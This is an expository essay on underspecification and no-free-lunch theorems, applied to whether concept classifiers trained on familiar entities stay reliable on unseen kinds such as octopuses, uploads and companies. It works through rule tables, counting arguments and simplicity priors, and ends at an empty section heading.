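# Underspecification, no-free-lunch theorems and the reliability of concept classifiers on unseen kinds of entity

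## The claim to be shown and the evidence available

A concept classifier is a trained function that takes a description of an entity and returns whether it falls under a concept such as "agent" or "person". A developer might train one on entities whose status few people doubt, with awake adults as positive examples and rocks and thermostats as negative ones. Users may then apply it to a sleeping patient, an octopus, a company or an upload (a hypothetical mind that runs as a computer simulation of a particular brain). These are different kinds of entity, where a kind is a group of entities that share a make-up.

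Many rules agree on every kind of entity in the training data but disagree on kinds outside it. Machine-learning researchers call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that score equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method beats chance on unseen inputs if all possible labellings are weighted equally. So anyone who argues that a classifier is reliable on kinds absent from its training data has to specify what, besides the labels, supports that claim.

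### Learning from labelled examples

Concept classifiers come from supervised learning, which means learning from examples that already carry the right answer. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, introduce the idea with a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to predict which papayas are tasty. Colour and softness are the features, "tasty" and "not tasty" are the labels, and the papayas that the newcomer has already eaten make up the training set. A learning algorithm takes the training set and returns a rule, h, that assigns a label to any papaya. The textbook assumes that papayas come from some probability distribution D and that a correct labelling function f exists. The algorithm has access to neither. The error of the rule is

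$$L_{D,f}(h) = P_{x \sim D}[h(x) \neq f(x)]$$

or, in words, the probability that h gives the wrong label to a random papaya from D. Both subscripts matter later: an error rate is always relative to one source of cases and one standard of correctness.

Low error on the training set is weak evidence that a classifier will do well on new cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a rule that stores the label of every papaya in the training set and returns "not tasty" for all others. It makes no errors on the training set but is wrong about half the time on new papayas, because half of all papayas in their example are tasty. This failure is called overfitting. To guard against it, practitioners split their data at random before training, train on one part, and use the other, the held-out test set, to estimate the error on new cases.

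*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together justify this estimate. The test data must be independent of the model, the test cases must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them. If these conditions hold and there are 1,000 test cases, the chance that the measured error rate lies more than five percentage points from the true one is at most about 1.3%, by Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value). Testing several models on the same data adds little error, provided that nobody chose the models by looking at the test cases. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), the estimates for k models on n test cases are then off by an amount of the order of √(log k / n), which is about 0.02 for 100 models and 10,000 cases. If people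 use earlier test results to build their next model, the bias can reach the order of √(k/n), which is 0.1 for the same numbers.

All of this applies only to the distribution D. Data from the same source as the training examples are in-distribution; data from a different source are out-of-distribution, or OOD. The mathematics gives no bound for OOD cases, because the test set contains no sample of them. Even staying in-distribution is hard. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, which the researchers attributed to subtle differences in how they had gathered the data. A larger change of source can also go unnoticed. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that a detector of malicious prompts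 scored 0.997 on held-out data from its training sources and 0.912 on sources left out of training, where 1 is a perfect ranking of malicious above harmless prompts.

An unseen kind of entity is a drastic change of source. A photograph taken last week still shows a dog or a teapot, whereas an uploaded mind differs in material from every awake human in the training set.

### Four rules that fit the same labels

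Suppose a developer describes entities by five yes/no features: human form (H), living tissue (B), acting now (A), an organisation that stores and pursues goals (O), and a single body (S). The developer writes each kind of entity as five digits in the order HBAOS, so an awake human is 11111 and a rock, which has only the last feature, is 00001. The developer labels awake humans as agents and rocks, trees and thermostats as non-agents, and wants to know whether sleepers, octopuses, uploads and companies are agents.

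| Kind | HBAOS | Label | Rule "O" | Rule "O and S" | Rule "H" | Rule "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake human | 11111 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rock | 00001 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Tree | 01001 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Thermostat | 00101 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Sleeper | 11011 | none | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Octopus | 01111 | none | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Upload | 00111 | none | yes | yes | no | no |
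| Company | 01110 | none | yes | no | no | yes |

All four rules reproduce every label. They would also score perfectly on a held-out set of ten thousand more awake humans, rocks, trees and thermostats, so a bigger test of the same sort cannot separate them. But on every unseen kind, at least two of them disagree. The labels do exclude some rules, since "B" fails on the tree, "A" on the thermostat and "S" on the rock. But they exclude none of the sixteen possible patterns of yes and no across the four unseen kinds.

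Something other than the labels must therefore determine which rule the developer ends up with. One factor is the hypothesis class, the set of rules from which the learning algorithm can choose. If the class contained only single-feature rules, only "H" and "O" would fit the labels, and the developer would at least know that the answer on sleepers is yes. Inductive bias is the broader term for whatever leads a learning algorithm to one rule rather than another that fits the data equally well. Its sources include a restricted hypothesis class and the architecture of a neural network.

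In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, the moons were always in the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. At least three rules solve this task: sorting by shape, by number of white pixels, or by location. No test on similar pictures can distinguish them. People tend to go by shape. The network, a standard one in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the objects. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have relied on location in this way. The choice of architecture, which had nothing to do with stars or moons, therefore determined the answers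 on new pictures. In the table, human form corresponds roughly to location and goal organisation to shape, because the two coincide in every labelled case.

The feature values in the table are stipulated, and some are generous. The company gets a 1 for living tissue because its staff are alive. The upload gets a 1 for a single body because it runs on one machine. The sleeper keeps its 1 for O because a person's goals persist during sleep.

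O would be the hardest of the five to measure in practice. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write that there is "no established methodology for reliably attributing goals to agentic systems". They had a language model navigate small grid mazes towards a goal square. Its performance held up when they rotated or mirrored the maze, as expected of a system that pursues the goal. But when they put a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. It is hard to tell from this behaviour whether the model's goal was only to reach the square or also to collect keys. Failure is ambiguous too, since a system may have a goal but lack the skill to reach it.

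A test that works on one kind of entity may also fail on another. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) gives the example of an intelligence test that researchers have validated on people. A dog would score zero on it, though dogs plainly have some intelligence. An interview about life plans would similarly underrate an octopus.

Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that there is a fact about whether a system has goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, consider a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random behaves like one that wants cheese. They also ask how an observer could tell whether a mouse's goal is to eat this cheese, to eat any cheese, or to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Abel, Barreto and colleagues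 (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar position from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from reward. An observer can describe even a broken thermostat, stuck at 20°, as having the goal of setting the room to 20°. The observer needs a further principle to dismiss that goal as meaningless, and Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as arbitrary.

The choice affects which rules fit the labels. If the thermostat gets a 1 for O, its description becomes 00111, the same as the upload's. The thermostat's "no" label would then refute the rules "O" and "O and S", and any rule over these five features that fits the labels would also have to classify uploads as "no". One contested measurement of a thermostat would thus settle the case of a mind simulated from a human brain. Stipulating the values avoids this problem and strengthens the example, because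 the four rules disagree even when every feature is read correctly.

### Three claims that a good score does not separate

The sentence "this classifier is reliable" can express three claims. The fit claim is that the classifier's answers match the labels on the kinds in its training data, including future cases from the same source. The transfer claim is that it gives the intended answer on a new kind, which is the answer implied by its developers' own understanding of the concept. The correctness claim is that the intended answer is right. In the notation above, fit is low error under D and f, transfer is low error under a different distribution with the same f, and correctness is whether f captures the concept.

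Suppose the developer uses "agent" to mean anything that has O. If training produced the rule "H", the fit claim is true, but the transfer claim is false for octopuses, uploads and companies. If training produced "O", both claims are true, but that doesn't settle whether a company really is an agent, which philosophers dispute. Conversely, a developer who means "O and S" may get a classifier that computes "O" and so counts companies as agents. If companies are in fact agents, the classifier is right about them by accident, and the developer has no more reason than before to trust it on the next kind of entity.

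Freiesleben and Zezulka draw a similar division for benchmarks, the standard test sets on which researchers compare models. In their terms, generalization is the step from a test score to the expected error on data from the same source, extrapolation is the step to other benchmarks, and conceptualization is the step to the task that the benchmark stands for. Extrapolation rests mainly on empirical evidence, and conceptualization mainly on argument about what the task is. They find that error rates on ImageNet are a poor guide to error rates on other image collections but that the ranking of models carries over well, and they advise researchers to make claims only about rankings. This advice is little help with a concept classifier, because a user who learns that one classifier does better than another on uploads still does not know whether either is reliable.

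### The parts of a reliability argument

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, to justify trusting a system before an accident tests it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the format to AI and divides it into a claim, the evidence, and an argument, meaning the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the same structure as M(F) ∧ A → I, where the measured scores of a set of models, M(F), together with some assumptions, A, imply the inference, I. If the evidence for the assumptions is weak, they want the inference narrowed until the evidence supports it.

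*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) gives the best template for stating the claim. It argues that calling a model "robust" means nothing until one has said what stays stable, what changes, over what range, and within what tolerance. Similarly, a claim about a concept classifier should state the concept, the kinds of entity covered, the error tolerated, the evidence, and the assumption that links the evidence to the claim.

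Developers need to list the kinds by name because success on one is weak evidence about another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared language models across several OOD test sets, controlling for each model's performance on familiar data, and found no clear pattern in whether success on one set went with success on another. The tolerated error should apply to each kind separately. If 990 of 1,000 cases are sleepers and ten are companies, "O" and "O and S" differ on only 1% of the cases, although one of them is wrong about every company. The acceptable error also depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would allow far less in a tool that supports clinical decisions than in a filter for emails from fraudulent publishers.

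A complete argument for the running example might start with the concept "agent", in a sense that includes sleepers and octopuses. The argument covers those two kinds and allows one wrong answer in a hundred on each, in case features are misread. The evidence is a near-perfect score on held-out humans, rocks, trees and thermostats. The linking assumption is that the classifier's answer does not depend on H or A. Apart from those two features, a sleeper and an octopus have the same description as an awake human, so a classifier that answers "yes" for the human must answer "yes" for them. The argument does not cover uploads and companies, which still differ from the human in B or S. The argument depends on the assumption about H and A, which the test score cannot support because the rule "H" would have earned the same score.

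## What no-free-lunch theorems prove and what they leave open

The argument for sleepers and octopuses depended on an assumption about human form and present activity that no test score could support. Philosophers recognized this problem long before anyone trained a classifier, and the no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical versions of it.

### Hume's problem and Goodman's "grue"

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The sun has risen every day so far, but supposing that it won't rise tomorrow involves no contradiction, so logic alone does not support the prediction that it will. Experience supports the prediction only circularly, because "induction has worked before, so it will work again" is itself an induction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*,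 compare the theorems to the logical half of Hume's argument. The theorems show that every learning method does badly in some logically possible situations. No theorem settles the other half, which is whether experience could give grounds for dismissing those situations.

In the 1950s Nelson Goodman raised a problem that remains even if induction is justified. He defined a word, "grue", that applies to a thing if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Before that date, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, the first one examined after the date will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. The evidence fits both patterns, so the advice to expect the future to resemble the past is useless until someone says in what respect.

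*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version of the no-free-lunch argument for AI safety. The argument works with any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding once people use the system. A response is "saferous" if it is safe and given while the condition holds, or dangerous and given afterwards. Any set of safe training examples is therefore also a set of saferous ones.

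For a concept classifier, kinds of entity take the place of dates. Let "agent*" mean the same as "agent" for awake humans, rocks, trees and thermostats, and let it apply to nothing else. The four labels in the running example fit "agent*" as well as they fit "agent". The rule "H" (human form) is a natural one, and it differs from the contrived-looking "agent*" on only one of the four unseen kinds, sleepers.

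### Counting the rules that remain

Ebtekar and colleagues formulate the theorem using only counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has observed the correct labels of m inputs. Then $k^{n-m}$ functions from inputs to labels fit the observations. For any unseen input, each label is assigned to that input by $k^{n-m-1}$ of those functions.

The proof is a counting argument. The observations determine a fitting function's value on m of the n inputs and put no constraint on the other n − m. Each of those can take any of k labels independently of the rest, so $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the observations. If we fix one unseen input and its label, n − m − 1 inputs remain free, so $k^{n-m-1}$ of the fitting functions assign that label to that input. This is exactly 1/k of them, whichever unseen input and label we choose.

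In the running example, five yes/no features make 2⁵ = 32 possible descriptions. Four have labels, which leaves 2²⁸, or 268,435,456, ways to label the other 28. Sleepers get a "yes" in half of these labellings. Fixing the answers for sleepers, octopuses, uploads and companies leaves 24 descriptions free, so each of the 16 possible patterns of answers occurs in 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, labellings. The four yeses produced by the rule "O" (goal organisation) therefore occur in exactly as many labellings as the pattern produced by "H" or four noes.

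Adding more examples of awake humans does not change the number of remaining labellings. Labelling a new kind of entity reduces that number, but gives information only about that kind. For example, if a panel of experts rules that octopuses are agents, the number of remaining labellings falls to 2²⁷, and uploads still get a "yes" in exactly half of them.

The same arithmetic gives a classifier's expected score. Whatever its four answers are, it gets all four unseen kinds right in 1 of their 16 possible labellings, three right in 4, two right in 6, one right in 4 and none right in 1. Its average score across the labellings is two out of four, the same as expected from coin flips.

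### Wolpert's theorem and the worst case

The best-known theorem of this family concerns learning algorithms and allows the label of an input to be partly a matter of chance. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, restates and defends the result, which he published in 1996. It is about off-training-set error, the error on inputs that the training set S does not contain:

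$$L_{D \setminus S}(h) = P_{(x,y) \sim D}[h(x) \neq y \mid x \notin S]$$

Let A(S) be the rule that algorithm A returns when it receives S, a set of m examples. Let U be the uniform distribution over all ways in which labels could depend on inputs. Then, for every algorithm A,

$$E_{D \sim U}\, E_{S \sim D^m}[L_{D \setminus S}(A(S))] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The proof uses the counting argument with probabilities in place of labels. For every situation where a rule has a 30% chance of error on an unseen input, there is a matching one where it has a 70% chance.

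Wolpert illustrates the result with two scientists who choose from the same set of algorithms. One uses cross-validation, which means she tests the algorithms on data held back from training and adopts the one with the fewest errors. The other runs the same test but adopts the one with the most errors. The two have the same off-training-set error when it is averaged uniformly over all possible targets. Wolpert complains that nobody has managed to write down the assumption that makes the first method better, although hardly any scientist doubts it.

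Most of learning theory uses the ordinary error $L_D$, which also counts inputs the learner has already seen. This usually makes little difference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a bound for $m$ training examples with $d$ yes/no features, where all combinations of features are equally likely. On average, the ordinary error and the error on unseen inputs then differ by at most $m \cdot 2^{-d}$, which is about one in a million for 40 features and a million examples.

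For a concept classifier, however, if D contains only awake humans, rocks, trees and thermostats, a training set with one of each contains every description that D can produce. The ordinary error can then be zero, but the off-training-set error is undefined until someone specifies how often sleepers, octopuses and other unseen kinds of entity will appear. Wolpert's definition lets the user weight unseen inputs in any way, and the uniform average is one half under every such weighting.

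The equality depends on how one scores mistakes. Suppose a classifier of personhood incurs a loss of 10 for answering "no" about a person and a loss of 1 for answering "yes" about a non-person. If both answers are equally likely to be right, always answering "yes" gives an average loss of 0.5 per unseen case, and always answering "no" gives 5. Wolpert acknowledges such "free lunches" for certain loss functions. The advantage of answering "yes" comes entirely from the unequal losses, so a classifier could have it without training on any examples.

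Another version of the theorem does not average over tasks. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove in their textbook that for every learner that sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is a task on which its expected error is at least 1/4, even though another learner solves that task perfectly. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls such results absolute because they do not depend on how situations are weighted. He proves several for learners that predict an endless sequence of zeros and ones. Here, a method succeeds on a sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are right. Each method succeeds on only countably many sequences (no more than there are whole numbers) and fails on uncountably many. This is because once a method is always right, its predictions determine the rest of the sequence. The method and a finite opening stretch therefore fix the whole sequence,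 and there are only countably many finite stretches.

Absolute results do not imply that all methods are equally good. Belot quotes Hilary Putnam's argument that for every learning machine, there is another that can learn everything the first can and something more. On such problems, some methods are strictly better than others, but none is best.

Whatever rule training returns in the running example, some labelling agrees with all four labels and contradicts the rule on all four unseen kinds. This holds without averaging over labellings, so anyone who claims that the classifier is reliable on those kinds needs a reason to exclude that labelling, whatever weight it deserves.

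### The dispute over the uniform average

Wolpert once summarised his results by writing that all algorithms are equivalent, on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to this average because it gives equal weight to every labelling, which amounts to tossing a fair coin for each description separately. We can then learn nothing about the label of a sleeping human from the label of an awake one, however similar the two are. Rao and colleagues, whom they quote, describe this as a universe "in which learning is impossible", so it is no surprise that all learning algorithms do equally well there.

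Learning theory proves that an algorithm that picks the rule with the fewest training errors does nearly as well as the best rule available to it, and that an algorithm that picks the rule with the most training errors does nearly as badly as the worst. Yet Wolpert's theorem implies that both algorithms have the same average error. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that these results are compatible, because under uniform weighting the best and worst available rules both have an error close to one half.

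Wolpert agrees that the real world need not be uniform, and says he uses the uniform distribution only as a tool. He holds that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is actually used on, and that a user who claims good performance has to argue for this alignment. She cannot do that just by saying that the world is not uniform, since as many non-uniform weightings favour the rival algorithm as favour hers. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only replaces a uniform average over labellings with one over weightings of labellings, which is no better motivated. They also doubt that a probability distribution over learning problems means anything. If it is supposed to describe degrees of belief, their objection is that philosophers and statisticians gave up long ago on the idea that the uniform distribution is uniquely neutral. If it is supposed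 to describe physical chances, they think Wolpert has to explain what produces them.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald have the stronger argument in this exchange, but it is of little use to the developer. It removes a reason to think that "O" is no better than guessing, without giving any reason to think that "O" is better than "H".

For example, suppose the developer considers only the four rules in the table and gives "O" a probability of 0.4 and the other three 0.2 each. This prior is far from uniform over the 2²⁸ labellings. The probability that uploads are agents is 0.6, because "O" and "O and S" both imply it. Bayes' rule multiplies each rule's probability by the probability that rule gave to the four observed labels, then rescales the results to sum to 1. All four rules predicted the labels perfectly, so their probabilities don't change, and the probability that uploads are agents stays at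 0.6. If the developer had instead given "H" 0.4 and the other three 0.2 each, that probability would have been 0.4 both before and after the labels.

### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also propose asking whether a learning algorithm makes good use of the bias its user supplies. In Wolpert's theorem, a learning algorithm is a function of the data alone, but many standard algorithms also need a model, which can be a hypothesis class or a prior probability distribution over rules. Such an algorithm has no fixed bias of its own, because the user supplies the bias each time by choosing the model.

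Their main example is empirical risk minimization, which takes a training set and a hypothesis class F and returns the rule $\hat{f}$ in F with the fewest training errors. If F is finite and the m training examples are independent draws from D, then whatever D is,

$$E[L_D(\hat{f})] \leq \min_{f \in F} L_D(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\log |F|}{2m}}$$

The expected error exceeds that of the best rule in F by at most the square-root term, which shrinks as the amount of data grows. Anyone who has reason to believe that F contains a good rule therefore has reason to trust the algorithm. No comparable result justifies the algorithm that returns the rule with the most errors, so the slogan that all algorithms are equivalent is misleading.

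If F contains all 2³² labellings of the 32 descriptions and the training set contains 10,000 examples, the square-root term in the guarantee is about 0.033. Some rule in F makes no errors on awake humans, rocks, trees and thermostats, so the expected error on those kinds is at most 3.3%, without any assumption about what agents are. But all 2²⁸ labellings that fit the training data meet the guarantee equally well, and they include every possible pattern of answers on the unseen kinds. If the developer shrinks F to the four rules in the table, the term falls to about 0.008, but the algorithm may still return any of the four.

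In *Overfitting has a limitation*, Suzuki and Wang (2025) prove a related no-free-lunch theorem for non-uniform sources. The amount of data needed grows with the exponential of the source's Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly the source spreads its cases. For a source that produces four descriptions equally often, that exponential is 4. Such a source is extremely easy to learn, so a high score on it is unimpressive.

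The model-relative guarantee requires that F contain a good rule and that future cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state both conditions and add that one can relax the second only slightly. Cases of an unseen kind violate the second condition by definition.

The developer can avoid this problem by choosing F so that all the rules in it that fit the labels agree on the unseen kind. Assuming that the classifier ignores H and A does this for sleepers and octopuses. The answer then follows from the data and F together. But to assume that F contains the right rule for "agent" is already to assume something about octopuses, before any training has taken place.

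Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge this. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that Hume made a logical mistake. Every induction needs some assumption, but it does not follow that every induction needs the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. The developer therefore has to defend only a specific claim, such as "whether something is an agent does not depend on what it is made of", which other people can examine and dispute. Support for that claim will still rest on some further assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this threatens an endless regress, and they observe that it soon leads out of machine learning and back to Hume's problem of induction. Their guarantee is therefore conditional on the model: the algorithm does well if the model is good. An unconditional guarantee would need a method that does well whatever the true labelling is, and the worst-case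 theorem shows that no such method exists.

The proposal also fits neural networks badly, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede. The rules that a large network can represent include almost any continuous function, so the hypothesis class excludes almost nothing. The usual training procedure, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the network in small steps until it makes few or no training errors. Among the very many settings that achieve this, the procedure tends towards particular ones, for reasons that researchers only partly understand. Nobody has written down the model, so nobody can inspect it for what it implies about octopuses. (Whether two training runs even reach the same rule is something that researchers can test by retraining.)

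For the same reason, a network's ability to represent the right concept is not an argument for its reliability. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that histograms can also approximate arbitrary functions, and nobody expects a histogram to generalise well for that reason.

### The appeal to simplicity

The usual candidate for the missing assumption is that simple rules are more likely to be right. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) make the most developed case for it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They measure the simplicity of a string x by its Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs x. At most a fraction $2^{1-k}$ of strings of a given length can be shortened by k bits or more, so about two in a million can be shortened by 20. A labelling drawn uniformly at random is therefore almost certain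 to have no pattern that a short program could exploit.

Goldblum and colleagues turn this into a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Draw labels for m data points at random from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p has an average log loss (a penalty that grows as the classifier gives the correct label less probability) of at least

$$\ln C - \frac{\ln 2}{m}\left(K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + \log(1/\delta) + c\right)$$

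where c is a small constant and ln C is the loss from guessing. A classifier can beat guessing on patternless labels only if its own program is long enough to store a good part of them.

Real datasets have structure that random labels lack. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of ordinary datasets to far below the size that random labels would need, even after counting the size of the network. They also found that networks favour simple patterns, even on kinds of data they weren't designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each column into a pixel, and gave the resulting images to a small convolutional network. The pixels had no meaningful arrangement, but the network predicted well on new rows, and a bound based on its compressed size accounted for most of its performance.

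Language models showed the same preference. The experimenters generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas and measured the probability that versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to each one. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence grew longer. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random settings produced repetitive sequences of ten symbols far more often than irregular ones.

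This is good evidence against taking the uniform average as a description of the world, but weak evidence about how classifiers perform on unseen kinds of entity. Goldblum and colleagues ask whether one learner can handle many different problems, and they explicitly separate that question from the failure of a trained model on out-of-distribution cases. Their tests on tabular data used new rows from the same table.

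A simple rule is also easy to confuse with a small hypothesis class. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers wrap around after 18. An unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the task is to predict where it sends 0. The obvious guess, f₁(x) = x, gives 0, but f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits the three values and gives 9. Class size is not a reason to prefer f₁. It belongs to the class of straight lines, which has only 361 of the 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, but f₂ also belongs to a class of 361, the polynomials that begin x³ − 4x² and leave the last two coefficients open. Learning theory's recommendation to use a small class therefore does not favour either function.

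The same is true of yes/no classifiers. Reversing the answers of every rule in a hypothesis class on some fixed set of inputs doesn't change the class's VC dimension, the standard measure of its flexibility. If those inputs are the entities on which H and O differ, the reversal turns "O" into "H" and "H" into "O". So a developer who trains with a small class containing "O" gets the same protection against overfitting as she would from the reversed class, which contains "H".

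Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the counting result also applies to the argument that simple rules deserve trust because they have worked before. Suppose there are N learning problems, each with n inputs and k labels, and the learner has seen the complete solutions to some of them. The earlier proof still holds if we treat each problem's number as the input and its whole solution as the label. Each of the $k^n$ possible solutions to the next problem occurs equally often among the sequences of problems that fit the solutions already seen. Even if the simplest rule had turned out right on every new kind for a hundred earlier concepts, such as "alive" or "edible", all 2³² labellings for "agent" would remain equally frequent.

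The result also applies to evolution. In Ebtekar and colleagues' toy model, each creature is born with a fixed function and survives a day only if its function gives the right output for that day's input. If the first generation contains all functions in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection can pass on a useful bias, but only if the first generation contains some functions in greater numbers than others. A record of success with "alive" and "edible" may still be worth citing as an argument from analogy, but whoever cites it should say why "agent" resembles those concepts.

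### Solomonoff induction and its critics

A further difficulty is that the length of a description depends on the language. Any preference can be described as a preference for simplicity, because for any probability distribution ν, one can design a code in which x has length log₂(1/ν(x)), rounded up, so that whatever ν favours is short.

Ray Solomonoff proposed the most general form of the simplicity preference in 1964. Solomonoff induction predicts with a weighted mixture of all possible programs, in which shorter programs weigh more. Its guarantee takes one line to derive. Let $\nu_i$ be the predictors, $w_i$ their weights, and $\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i \nu_i(x)$ the probability that the mixture gives to a sequence x. Write L(ν, x) = log(1/ν(x)) for the total log loss of ν on x. The mixture gives x at least the probability $w_i \nu_i(x)$, so

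$$L(\xi, x) - L(\nu_i, x) \leq \log \frac{1}{w_i}$$

The left side is the mixture's regret, or how much worse it does than predictor i. The regret is small if predictor i has a short program and therefore a large weight. No computer can carry out the full calculation, because it would have to determine which programs ever stop producing output, so the method is an ideal to compare real learners with.

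Ebtekar and colleagues' main contribution is to change what counts as short. They let the programs consult a store q of everything the learner already has, such as software, books and earlier data. A rule is then "accessible" if a short program can produce it with the help of q. Write $M^q$ for the resulting mixture and $\mu_p$ for a rival predictor with code p. Their theorem is

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \overset{+}{\leq} MI^q(p : x)$$

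The term on the right is how many bits shorter the description of x becomes when p is available as well as q. The plus sign stands for a constant that depends only on the choice of reference computer. So a rival can do much better than the ideal learner only if its code already contains information about the answers that the learner lacks. Ebtekar and colleagues present this as the only known answer to the no-free-lunch result for learning from past problems. They claim that no realistic alternative predicts much better than $M^q$, but they do not promise that $M^q$ itself predicts well.

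Wolpert argues that people who use Solomonoff induction against his theorems assume a prior that favours short programs and then show that some algorithms do better under that prior, which he never denied. Ebtekar and colleagues raise a similar objection to Goldblum and colleagues, asking which language they measure low complexity in and why they use that one. Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring it relative to the information the learner actually has. This is better than choosing a language arbitrarily, but it identifies which rules a learner can reach, not which rules are true.

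The theorem's restriction to log loss matters more for classifiers. Under log loss, a predictor can hedge by giving a probability of 50%, but a classifier that must answer yes or no cannot. Ebtekar and colleagues adapt an argument of Putnam's to show that an adversary could construct a sequence on which every yes/no answer based on $M^q$ is wrong, although at least one of "always yes" and "always no" would be right at least half the time. They regard such sequences as unnatural and leave a bound for other losses to future work.

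The choice of language also matters when data are few. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Leike and Hutter that, for sequences of any given finite length, a suitable choice of reference computer makes Solomonoff's method favour whatever one likes. The standard defence is that changing the language adds only a constant to the regret, which becomes negligible over a long run of data, but a developer with four unseen kinds has no such run. Predicting 50% for each kind gives a total log loss of four bits, so a bound with more than four bits of slack allows the ideal learner to do worse than these 50% predictions.

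The regret bound also assumes that the learner receives the right answer after each prediction. Take a mixture with equal weights on "O" and "H", and suppose "O" is correct. The mixture gives octopuses a 50% chance of being agents and loses one bit. After receiving the answer that they are agents, it drops "H" and assigns probability 1 to the right answers about uploads and companies. Its total regret is one bit, the most the bound allows. A classifier in use often receives no answer after classifying the octopus, so it still gives the upload a 50% chance of being an agent.

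### What simplicity says about "O" and "H"

In the running example, a preference for simple rules does not decide between "H" and "O", the two single-feature rules that fit the labels, because they are equally short. Of the 112 rules that depend on at most two of the five features, 15 fit the labels. These 15 rules classify the unseen kinds as follows.

| Kind | Fitting rules that answer "yes" | Fitting rules that answer "no" |
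|---|---|---|
| Sleeper | 12 | 3 |
| Octopus | 8 | 7 |
| Upload | 6 | 9 |
| Company | 8 | 7 |

Simplicity cuts 268 million labellings to 15. It clearly favours "yes" for sleepers, but favours neither answer by much for the other three kinds.

Even this depends on the choice of the five features. Suppose the developer replaces O with a new feature R, which is 1 when H and O have the same value and 0 when they differ. No information is lost, because H and R together determine O. R is 1 for all four labelled kinds, so "H" is now the only single-feature rule that fits the labels, and "O" has to be written as the longer rule "H if R, otherwise not H". A learner that prefers short rules therefore classifies uploads as non-agents. If the developer keeps O and replaces H with R instead, "O" is the only single-feature rule that fits, "H" becomes the longer rule, and the learner classifies uploads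 as agents. Goodman made the same point about his emeralds when he observed that a speaker who grew up with "grue" would need to mention a date to define "green".

Ebtekar and colleagues would say that the learner's situation determines the language. For a neural network, that situation includes its architecture, its earlier training and the form in which it receives descriptions. Which of the two rules is simpler is then an empirical question, and the simpler one may be wrong, as location was in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment with stars and moons. A photograph shows human form directly, whereas goal organisation has to be inferred from behaviour over time, so a classifier of photographs would probably learn "H" more easily. A classifier built on a language model might learn the other rule more easily, because people have written a great deal about clever octopuses and scheming companies.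 The four labels are then no longer the only evidence, so a reliability argument should also cite that text and the disagreements in it.

Ebtekar and colleagues suggest using their ideal learner, $M^q$, to diagnose classifiers' mistakes. Image classifiers often tell water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. If $M^q$ would not make the same mistake given the same information, a better algorithm might help. If it would, the problem is the information, and people should ask what they know that the learner was not given. With four labels and five digits per entity, the ideal learner cannot tell "O" from "H" unless q contains something about agents. The developer, who means "O", knows that a human shape is not what makes something an agent, but none of her labels express this.

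## Testing whether training has settled the classifier's behaviour

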